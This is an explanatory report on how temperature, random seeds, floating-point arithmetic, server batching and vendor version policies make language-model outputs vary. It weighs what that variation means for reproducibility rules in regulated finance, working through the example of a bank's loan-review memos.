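# Sampling Variability in Generative Models and Reproducibility Rules in Regulated Finance

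## How a language model draws its answers, and why finance asks for reproducible results

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or code by drawing from a probability distribution. Large language models, the most familiar kind, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most services pick each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Banks, brokers and insurers use these models under rules that require them to test the models they rely on, keep records of their business and explain certain decisions to customers. People in the industry often summarize those rules as a demand for reproducible results. Random selection makes that demand harder to meet, but how much harder depends on what the random selection does and on what "reproducible" means.

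Suppose a bank uses a language model to review personal loan applications. The model receives the whole file (the application form, payslips, bank statements and a credit report) and returns a short memo that recommends approving the loan, declining it, or referring the case to a human underwriter. A loan officer reads the memo and usually follows it. Two years later the customer complains, or a supervisor (a public body that oversees financial firms, such as the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) selects the file for review. The bank runs the file through the model again, and the second memo recommends the opposite.

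Few financial firms give a model that much influence over customers yet, but many are close. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which they published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of those firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) used a slightly different measure, putting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools, at 17% of use cases. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), 80% used them to support decisions. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive work such as executing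 trades or approving customer outcomes.

A worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, CCAF (2026), similarly found that 71% of participating financial firms used generative AI. The most common uses of AI in general were customer support and internal tasks such as process automation and software engineering. About 54% of the firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, but that figure includes older statistical methods and comes from firms that volunteered to take part. *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks now use generative AI specifically to assess credit risk, as well as to write emails and predict which trades will fail to settle.

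### Scores, probabilities and temperature

At each step, a language model takes all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, in which "all" has a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

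Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable token. Sebastian Raschka gives the formula in its usual form. Number the tokens in the vocabulary from 1 to $n$ and call their scores $s_1$ to $s_n$. At any temperature $T$ above zero, the chance of drawing token $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T} + \dots + e^{s_n/T}}.$$

Suppose the bank's model has written its memo up to the word "Recommendation", and the scores for the next token are 2 for approve, 1 for decline and 0 for refer. This example ignores the many thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are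 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. The last column of the table shows how often two independent runs on the same file would end in different recommendations, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Temperature | Approve | Decline | Refer | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |
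| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row uses greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Raschka explains that many services treat a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding. On this file, greedy decoding always gives "approve".

Lowering the temperature helps much less when two scores are close. At a given temperature, the odds of approve against decline depend only on the gap between their scores. Here the gap is 1, so the odds are $e^{1/T}$. For a borderline file with scores of 2 for approve and 1.9 for decline, the model would recommend approval only 62% of the time, even at a temperature of 0.2. A low temperature therefore helps least with borderline applicants, whose recommendations are the most likely to change on a second run.

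A bank could set the temperature to zero, but most services don't do this by default because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, text from greedy decoding tends to be generic and repetitive. Drawing from the unmodified probabilities can produce strange sentences, because a vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that together they turn up fairly often. A moderate temperature is a compromise between the two. Many services also add a filter. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. These filters can change outcomes in ways a lender might not expect. With *k* set to 2, the loan model at temperature 1 would recommend approval 73% of the time and refusal 27%, and it could never refer a file like this one to an underwriter.

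### The draw and the seed

To make the draw, the software needs a random number between 0 and 1. It lays the probabilities end to end along that interval. At temperature 1, "approve" covers 0 to 0.665, "decline" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "refer" covers the rest. A draw of 0.40 therefore gives "approve", and 0.80 gives "decline".

The numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws in the same order. If the probabilities are also the same at every step, the model will write the same memo word for word, so sampling doesn't by itself rule out repeatability. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running models that accepts a seed with each request and can repeat an answer exactly at temperatures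 above zero, provided the arithmetic also comes out the same each time.

That proviso matters because a seed fixes only the draws. The earlier draw of 0.80 means decline at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.5 the approve stretch reaches to 0.867, so the same draw means approve. Anything else that moves the boundaries, such as a new version of the model, can have the same effect. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between ordinary processors and graphics chips, even with identical seeds. The answer also depends on which seed the bank chose. If that seed yields 0.80 at temperature 1, this applicant is refused on every run, even though the probability of approval is 67%.

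A memo takes hundreds of draws, one for each token. Even if the most probable token had a 99% chance at every position, a 300-token memo would consist entirely of most-probable tokens only about 5% of the time, so wording will differ between runs far more often than recommendations do. But the wording can affect the recommendation, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores. A memo that opens by calling the applicant's income steady will probably lead to different scores for "approve" and "decline" than one that opens by saying the income varies a lot. If the memo gives its reasons first, the 67% in the example depends on which tokens were drawn earlier.

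### Three sources of difference between runs

Sampling variation is the difference between outputs caused by the random draw of tokens. Greedy decoding removes it, as does a fixed seed if the probabilities stay the same.

Numerical variation comes from rounding and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and it remains at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even at that setting, commercial services don't reliably return the same output for the same prompt, mainly because the arithmetic on a shared server depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The scores usually change very little, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model chooses.

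Version change covers every difference caused by altering the model, its settings or the software that serves it. The model's parameters can stay the same. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a September 2025 report from Anthropic that its model Claude had produced random anomalies because of a fault in the surrounding software, a wrongly compiled sampling algorithm.

All three sources of variation could have contributed to the changed recommendation when the bank reran its loan file after two years, and the two memos alone won't show which ones did. Greedy decoding would have removed only the first, random sampling. To prevent numerical variation, whoever runs the model has to control the arithmetic. To prevent version change, the bank needs continued access to the old model and software, which often belong to a vendor.

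### What "reproducible" can mean

In discussions of financial regulation, the word covers at least five demands:

- Repeatability: the same system, given the same loan file, returns the same output.
- Replication: an independent party can rebuild or re-test the model from its documentation and reach the same findings about it.
- Reconstruction: the bank can show from stored records what it asked, what the model answered and what the loan officer did, without running the model again.
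- Reasons: the bank can tell a declined applicant the actual grounds for the decision.
- Equal treatment: applicants in the same relevant circumstances get the same outcome.

A system can meet some of these and fail others. A bank that stores every file and memo can reconstruct its decisions even if the model never gives the same answer twice. Without those records, even a perfectly repeatable model won't help once the vendor has withdrawn it. A model can also produce the same memo on every run and still give the wrong reasons.

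Some software developers already choose explicitly between these meanings. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis in engineering. The tool passes a seed and a temperature to the model's provider, but the paper doesn't promise identical output, because that can't be guaranteed across vendors. It bases its claim to reproducibility on a log of digital fingerprints showing what the tool sent and received, which is a form of reconstruction in the terms above.

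### The strict argument

The case against using sampled models for regulated decisions has a simple form:

1. Regulated decisions must be reproducible.
2. A decision is reproducible only if the same input always gives the same output.
3. Sampled models do not always give the same output for the same input.
4. Therefore sampled models may not make regulated decisions.

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work on financial services at IBM, come close to stating all of it. They write that AI-driven decisions must be reproducible months or years later for examiners, and that "regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs." By default, their test counts two answers as identical only if every character matches. They also describe a case much like the loan example, in which a bank must show that identical customer profiles lead to identical decisions. But their conclusion is narrower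 than the fourth line. They would allow regulated work for the small models that gave identical answers at temperature zero, and they class a larger model that did not as non-compliant.

Few people openly dispute the first premise, perhaps because almost everyone accepts it in at least one of the five senses. It is less clear which cases the premise covers. In the loan example, the model only recommends and the officer decides. Most UK firms describe their use of agents the same way. A defender of the strict argument can reply that if the officer nearly always follows the memo, the variation in the model's output still reaches the customer.

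There is good evidence that the third premise holds for typical commercial services, though it fails for a model running on software built to give reproducible output. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent repeated identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, covering seven models from three providers, using the most deterministic sampling settings each accepted. The task was to judge whether documents met regulatory requirements for medical devices, which resembles checking a loan file against lending policy. Every deployment gave differing assessments for at least one request, and in 12 of the 14 the label itself changed, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Suzuki also found that the same openly available model was reproducible or not depending only on how it was served.

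The second premise is the most disputed, though it is long established in practice. According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a comment piece in Risk.net, model risk management (the way a firm documents, tests and monitors the models it relies on) has assumed for more than two decades that given inputs lead to "a stable and repeatable output". That assumption has a practical advantage, which an article from the events company Informa Connect explains by comparing a deterministic system to a vending machine. If the same button delivers a different snack one day, something has broken, and an engineer can find the fault.

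The same article rejects the premise for language models. It argues that two different answers to one question may both be defensible, so validation, the assessment of whether a model works as intended, should describe the spread of answers over many runs. For the loan file, a validator might run the model 200 times at temperature 1, which would measure the approval rate of 67% to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. The bank would then have to decide whether it can accept the model recommending refusal a quarter of the time on the same file.

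The disagreement is partly about how to read the rules. The strict argument works only if "reproducible" means the same thing in its first two premises, and the official language allows more than one meaning. For instance, Khatchadourian and Franco quote the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as requiring "consistent and traceable decision-making". They take this to support a test of identical outputs, but it could also mean that a bank should apply one lending policy to everybody and keep a record of each case.

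## Why the same request can give different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling variation from a bank's loan memos, but not the numerical variation that comes from how computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. In September 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab explained the consequences using an imaginary format with three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 should give 1,253.4, but the format stores it as 1,250.

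Any floating-point addition can lose digits, and the loss depends on the order, so floating-point addition is not associative. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The lab took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

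Language models usually run in BF16, a much coarser format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half of that gap, so adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In the finer 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total for these numbers.

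### From a busy server to a different sentence

A model adds up thousands of products to produce each score. This work usually runs on graphics cards (GPUs), which a server uses efficiently by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish, and the software picks the fastest way to divide up the sums for each batch size. It may therefore add the numbers for one loan file in one order on a quiet night and in a different order at midday.

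How often this changes the memo depends on how often two tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of positions the gap was under 0.1. The borderline loan file in the previous section, with scores of 2 for approve and 1.9 for decline, has a gap of 0.1, right at that cutoff.

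Yuan and colleagues recorded one such tie. In one run, the two most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose the most likely token each time, so the answers diverged, with "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

Once two answers to the same request differ, they rarely match again, because every later token depends on the text so far. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, used the model Llama-3.1-8B to generate 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches at six requests per second. The two versions of an answer commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most had almost no matching tokens between the first difference and the second. The study compared tokens position by position, so a single extra word can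 make everything after it count as different even if the meaning hardly changes.

### One thousand biographies of Richard Feynman

In the best-known demonstration, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large openly available model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

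All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City", which is also correct. Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992 runs, which diverged later.

The lab then replaced some of the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics card, with versions whose results don't depend on the batch. All 1,000 texts came out the same. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one card to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

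This result also bears on why the outputs vary. People often attribute the variation to parallel threads. A graphics card runs thousands of calculations at once, and if each one added its result to a running total as soon as it finished, the results would be added in whatever order the calculations finished. The lab rejects this explanation and quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues as an example.

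The lab objects that the same graphics card can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and return identical bits each time, even though it does the work in parallel. The operation that would create a race between threads, called an atomic add, is usually absent when a model generates text. Given exactly the same batch, the server returns the same output. The same request can get different answers because the batch also depends on what other customers send, which no customer controls. This would also be true of a server without graphics cards.

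Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware. Both changes alter the order of addition even without a race, so their measurements don't depend on the explanation that threads race.

A bank with its own server could avoid the problem by processing one request at a time, but Gond and colleagues warn that this severely reduces throughput. It also wouldn't help with older decisions, because a memo regenerated on an idle machine may not match the one the same model wrote on a busy machine.

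### What has to stay fixed

Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To achieve it, the lab had to change three operations that each add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires summing their squares. When the batch is large, each of the card's processing cores can handle whole lists. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so fast software splits each list among several cores and combines the partial sums. The invariant version keeps each list on one core, even when this leaves other cores idle.

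Matrix multiplication has the same difficulty and a second one. Graphics cards have built-in instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, and instructions for different block sizes may add in different orders. The lab solved this by using one configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20% compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found a 63% loss of speed, partly because the kernels didn't use newer hardware features.

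Attention, which draws information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. Servers often process a long prompt in chunks, and they cache intermediate results for reuse. The sums for the 1,000th token must run in the same order whether the previous 999 tokens come from the cache or from the current calculation. Servers also have to split long texts among cores for speed. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 cached entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. A conventional kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 on one run and a different number of pieces on the next.

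Researchers later found more ways the batch can affect the result. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving software chooses among several kernels based on the batch. Even if each kernel is batch-invariant on its own, two that compute the same sum can round it differently.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the whole system. For a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. The paper uses this standard to test vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models.

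On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's ordinary mode gave matching scores in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, but in only 3 of 14 comparisons between a fresh prompt and one partly or wholly in the cache. Sending the same file twice in a row can therefore change the scores, because the second request reuses work from the first. vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching scores every time on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma3-4B, that mode gave matching scores in 193 of 296 batch comparisons with one attention kernel, and in none of 90 comparisons between different ways of chunking the prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches in every category on Gemma3-4B.

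These results make the modes look less reliable than most users would find them. Qin and colleagues counted any difference in the scores, however small, and most small differences don't change a token. Gemma 3 also isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. But a bank that needs exact repetition would be wise to test its own model and settings, whatever the mode is called.

Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that it meets the standard. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either program's ordinary mode.

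### Number formats, cards and experts

Even with batch invariance, changing the number format or hardware can alter the output. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia card (L40S and A100), two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

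The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy across the 12 configurations had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly finer rounding, and zero in FP32. The length of its answers in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

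Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the accuracy figure looks more dramatic than it would on a longer test. On the larger MATH500 set, more than 90% of this model's answers differed somewhere between configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. Most of the changes in wording did not affect whether the answer was right. In FP32, 2.2% of the answers differed.

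FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed. Some services instead use 8-bit formats to save money. Xin and colleagues warn that these formats can scale all the numbers in a batch by a shared factor, which is another way for each result to depend on the other requests.

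The type of card matters because different generations use different kernels and internal arithmetic, some of which the manufacturer doesn't document. Cooper and colleagues compared A100, L40S and H100 cards using greedy decoding in BF16. The text differed between at least two card types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

They also offer a way to estimate the risk for an answer of a given length. Moving from one card to another shifted the gap between the top two scores by a median of 0.063 in BF16. A token can flip only if the gap is smaller than the shift and the shift goes in the right direction, which happens about half the time. If $p$ is the chance of a flip at one token, the chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is

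$$1 - (1 - p)^L.$$

For close calls, the chance that the gap is below some small value $x$ was between $0.06x$ and $0.17x$, depending on the model. With $0.1x$ as a middle value, $p$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063$, or about 0.3%. A 300-token loan memo would then have roughly a 60% chance of differing on another type of card. This estimate is rough because it uses gaps from mostly mathematical text, and the method's predictions tended to be higher than the measured rates. With LayerCast, the median shift between A100 and L40S cards was 0.000018, which lowers the memo's chance of differing to about 0.03%.

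Reducing rounding error tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates the risk. Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, instead makes the most common calculations add in the same order on every card. It removed all differences between the three card types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the other, one problem still differed because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't control. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

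Large models are often too big for one card, so several cards share the work and add up their partial results. Changing the number of cards changes the order of those additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that batch-invariant kernels don't solve this problem. According to Xin and colleagues, a newer set called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels solves it by fixing a single order for the additions within and between cards.

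Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest, add another kind of near-tie. In these models, a router sends each token to the few sub-networks, or experts, with the highest scores. If rounding swaps two experts with nearly equal scores, different parameters process the token, and a tiny difference can become a large one. The batch also affects how tokens are processed. Xin and colleagues found that the software looks up its settings for the expert calculations in a table, according to the number of tokens in the batch. Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so other customers' requests can displace a token. *Detent* excludes such designs because its guarantee assumes that each output depends mathematically only on its own input.

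### Deterministic modes and what they cost

By late 2026 both vLLM and SGLang offered a mode based on the lab's work, off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. It works on recent Nvidia cards and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The page also lists batch invariance as incomplete for models of certain sizes when they run across several cards, though none of the tested models is affected.

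SGLang's deterministic mode has also expanded. When it launched in September 2025, LMSYS reported that, over 50 trials per test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced one. At that time, the deterministic mode supported only models without a mixture-of-experts design and was reliable on at most two GPUs. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model. Both programs accept a seed for temperatures above zero. A bank that buys its model from a vendor can use these features only if the vendor offers them.

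The main objection to these deterministic modes has been that they are slow, and Gond and colleagues make it most forcefully. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, including the ten requests that didn't need one, and total throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

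Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the normal fast kernels and then checks it in fixed-size blocks. If a token doesn't match, the software returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need repeatability skip the check, which could suit a bank that wants repeatable credit memos but doesn't mind variation in its internal chatbot.

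Another approach is to keep the batch shape constant. Many kernels give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads small batches to a repeatable size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape. It reports that this adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it. Those tests used batches of four, which is small for a commercial server.

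*Detent* keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. It needs 10 to 20 minutes of tuning for each type of traffic, and it can run up to four times slower if the tuning suits the traffic poorly. Retuning can also change the generated text, so a bank would have to record the tuning along with the model version.

The figures below come from different models, cards and measures of speed, so they indicate the trend better than they rank the methods.

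| Source | What it measured | Cost compared with the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, with the improved attention kernel | 62% longer |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode at launch | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | One deterministic request among 11 in SGLang | 56% less text per second |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the delay per token |
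| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape in vLLM | 5.4% to 6.9% longer |
| Xin and colleagues | *Detent* in vLLM and SGLang | 1.04 to 1.17 times the delay per token |

The existing modes performed worst on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the software could process them. In two further tests without a growing queue, they still took at least twice as long as *Detent*. Xin and colleagues also found LLM-42 slower than *Detent* for live traffic, even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers. *Detent* is their own system, and they had moved LLM-42 to newer software for the comparison, though their version of LLM-42 performed within 1.1% of the original in live-traffic tests.

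The Chinese developer DeepSeek built repeatability into its V4 model from the beginning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use, "with minimal performance overhead". The report gives debugging and consistent training as the reasons, and training is also a main motive for much of the other work on repeatability. Training software updates a model using text that the serving software generates, and if the two calculate slightly different probabilities, training can become unstable. AI developers therefore have reason to reduce the overhead of repeatability even if banks don't ask for it.

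### Repeatable and wrong

Xin and colleagues also found that making a model's output repeatable barely changed its accuracy. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. In SGLang's ordinary mode, the load changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. In the deterministic mode, the text never changed, and accuracy was 93.6%, about the same as in the ordinary mode. The model therefore repeated the same answers on the 84 problems it was marked as getting wrong. Some of those were mistakes in the test's answer key, but the model still got 3% to 4% wrong on a corrected set.

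Qin and colleagues also note that a system can satisfy their definition while producing text that differs from what the model should produce. Fixing the order of addition settles every near-tie the same way each time, but engineers choose that order for speed and consistency, and it has no bearing on which answer is better. A borderline applicant could therefore get the worse result on every run because of a rounding error.

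Repeatability also doesn't protect against small changes in the request, because a reworded prompt is a different input and no control over the arithmetic can make the model treat it as the same one. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran prompts 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. With identical prompts, the ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms or lightly rephrased the prompts, it rose to 0.57 and 0.27. In 30 runs, the number of different texts would rise from about seven to about 17 for the first model and from about three to about eight for the second. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Nicholson also counted any change of wording as a new answer, so the figures don't measure how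 often a yes would become a no.

The prompt can also change without the user seeing it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, outputs that would otherwise have matched differed on up to 37.6% of problems, which looked just like a hardware fault. A bank that used this template and reran its loan file two years later would send the model a different prompt.

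## What seeds, fixed settings and version pins guarantee on a vendor's service

Only whoever runs the server can use most of the remedies in the previous section. A bank that rents its model sends each loan file to the vendor through an API, an interface between the two companies' software, and can control only the settings the API offers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been removing some of those settings.

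### Seeds and temperature

In November 2023 OpenAI began accepting a seed with each request and returning a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration of the servers running the model. A customer could repeat a request with the same seed and settings, then compare fingerprints to see whether the configuration had changed. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, OpenAI said, the outputs would "mostly be identical", with a small chance of a difference. It expected its updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year.

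By November 2026 OpenAI had marked both features as deprecated, which usually means they still work but will eventually be removed. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's text interfaces, still describes the seed as only a "best effort". OpenAI recommends a different interface, the Responses API, for new projects. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could not find a way to set a seed in that API.

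Temperature settings are also disappearing, at least from models that reason at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support custom temperature or top-p values. Under the general rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove these settings for models in the family unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons, to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. A bank can therefore still request greedy decoding from Luna, but only by switching off its reasoning, which would probably make the loan memos worse.

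Anthropic has gone further by removing temperature, top-p and top-k from the API version of 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. That version returns an error if a request includes them. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. Only customers who combine an older API version with an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, can still set temperature to zero. Anthropic advises everyone else to guide the model through the prompt, and it offers no seed as a substitute.

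Google's promises were similar to OpenAI's early ones. In September 2025, before the release of Gemini 4, Google Cloud told customers that responses at temperature zero are only "mostly deterministic". The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, describes the seed in Google's models as a best effort at repeatable output, without a guarantee. If the customer doesn't set a seed, the service uses a random one.

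Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, gave the most candid warning. In December 2025 it said that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint both matched. In its own demonstration, Microsoft asked three times for a story about the beginning of the universe, with the seed set to 42. Two of the stories describe the sudden appearance of a tiny point of light in the same words, but their next sentences differ.

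When a service refuses a setting, it returns an error that a developer will notice. But OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many vendors' models, silently ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, and the request succeeds. A bank using OpenRouter could therefore log a temperature of zero for a memo that the model had sampled in the ordinary way.

Customers can still control the form of an answer. OpenAI's structured outputs, for example, force the model to follow a template, which could require the loan memo to contain exactly one of the words "approve", "decline" and "refer" in the same place every time. This makes recommendations easy to count over 200 runs, but it doesn't determine which word the model picks.

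### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement dates

A pinned version is a name that always refers to the same model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, where the date identifies the version. An alias is a name that the vendor can point at a newer model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it three times between its launch in May 2026 and early October. A bank that used this alias for loan memos would have switched models three times without changing its own software.

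Newer model names often have no date, which makes it harder to tell whether they refer to a fixed version. Anthropic states that the undated name claude-opus-5 is fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that customers can lock in a version by choosing a snapshot, but in September 2026 the only name it listed was gpt-6-astra, so customers can't tell whether OpenAI will later point that name at a revised model.

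The vendor can also change the software around a model without changing the model's name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their tests. A bank that sent scanned payslips to GPT-6 Sol on 23 September might have received a different memo for the same scans a week later.

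A setting's meaning can also change between versions. Anthropic changed the amount of reasoning at each effort level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, so "high" isn't the same on both. A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Claude Fable 5.2.

Pinning a version works only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. The table gives four recent examples.

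| Model | Date in the version name | Vendor gave notice | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

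GPT-4.1 received half the notice that OpenAI's policy promises for generally available models. None of the four models stayed available for two years after the date in its name, as long as the customer in the loan example took to complain. Newer models don't come with a longer guarantee. Anthropic commits to keeping Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, so if the bank uses it for a memo in December 2026, the bank can't count on rerunning the file a year later.

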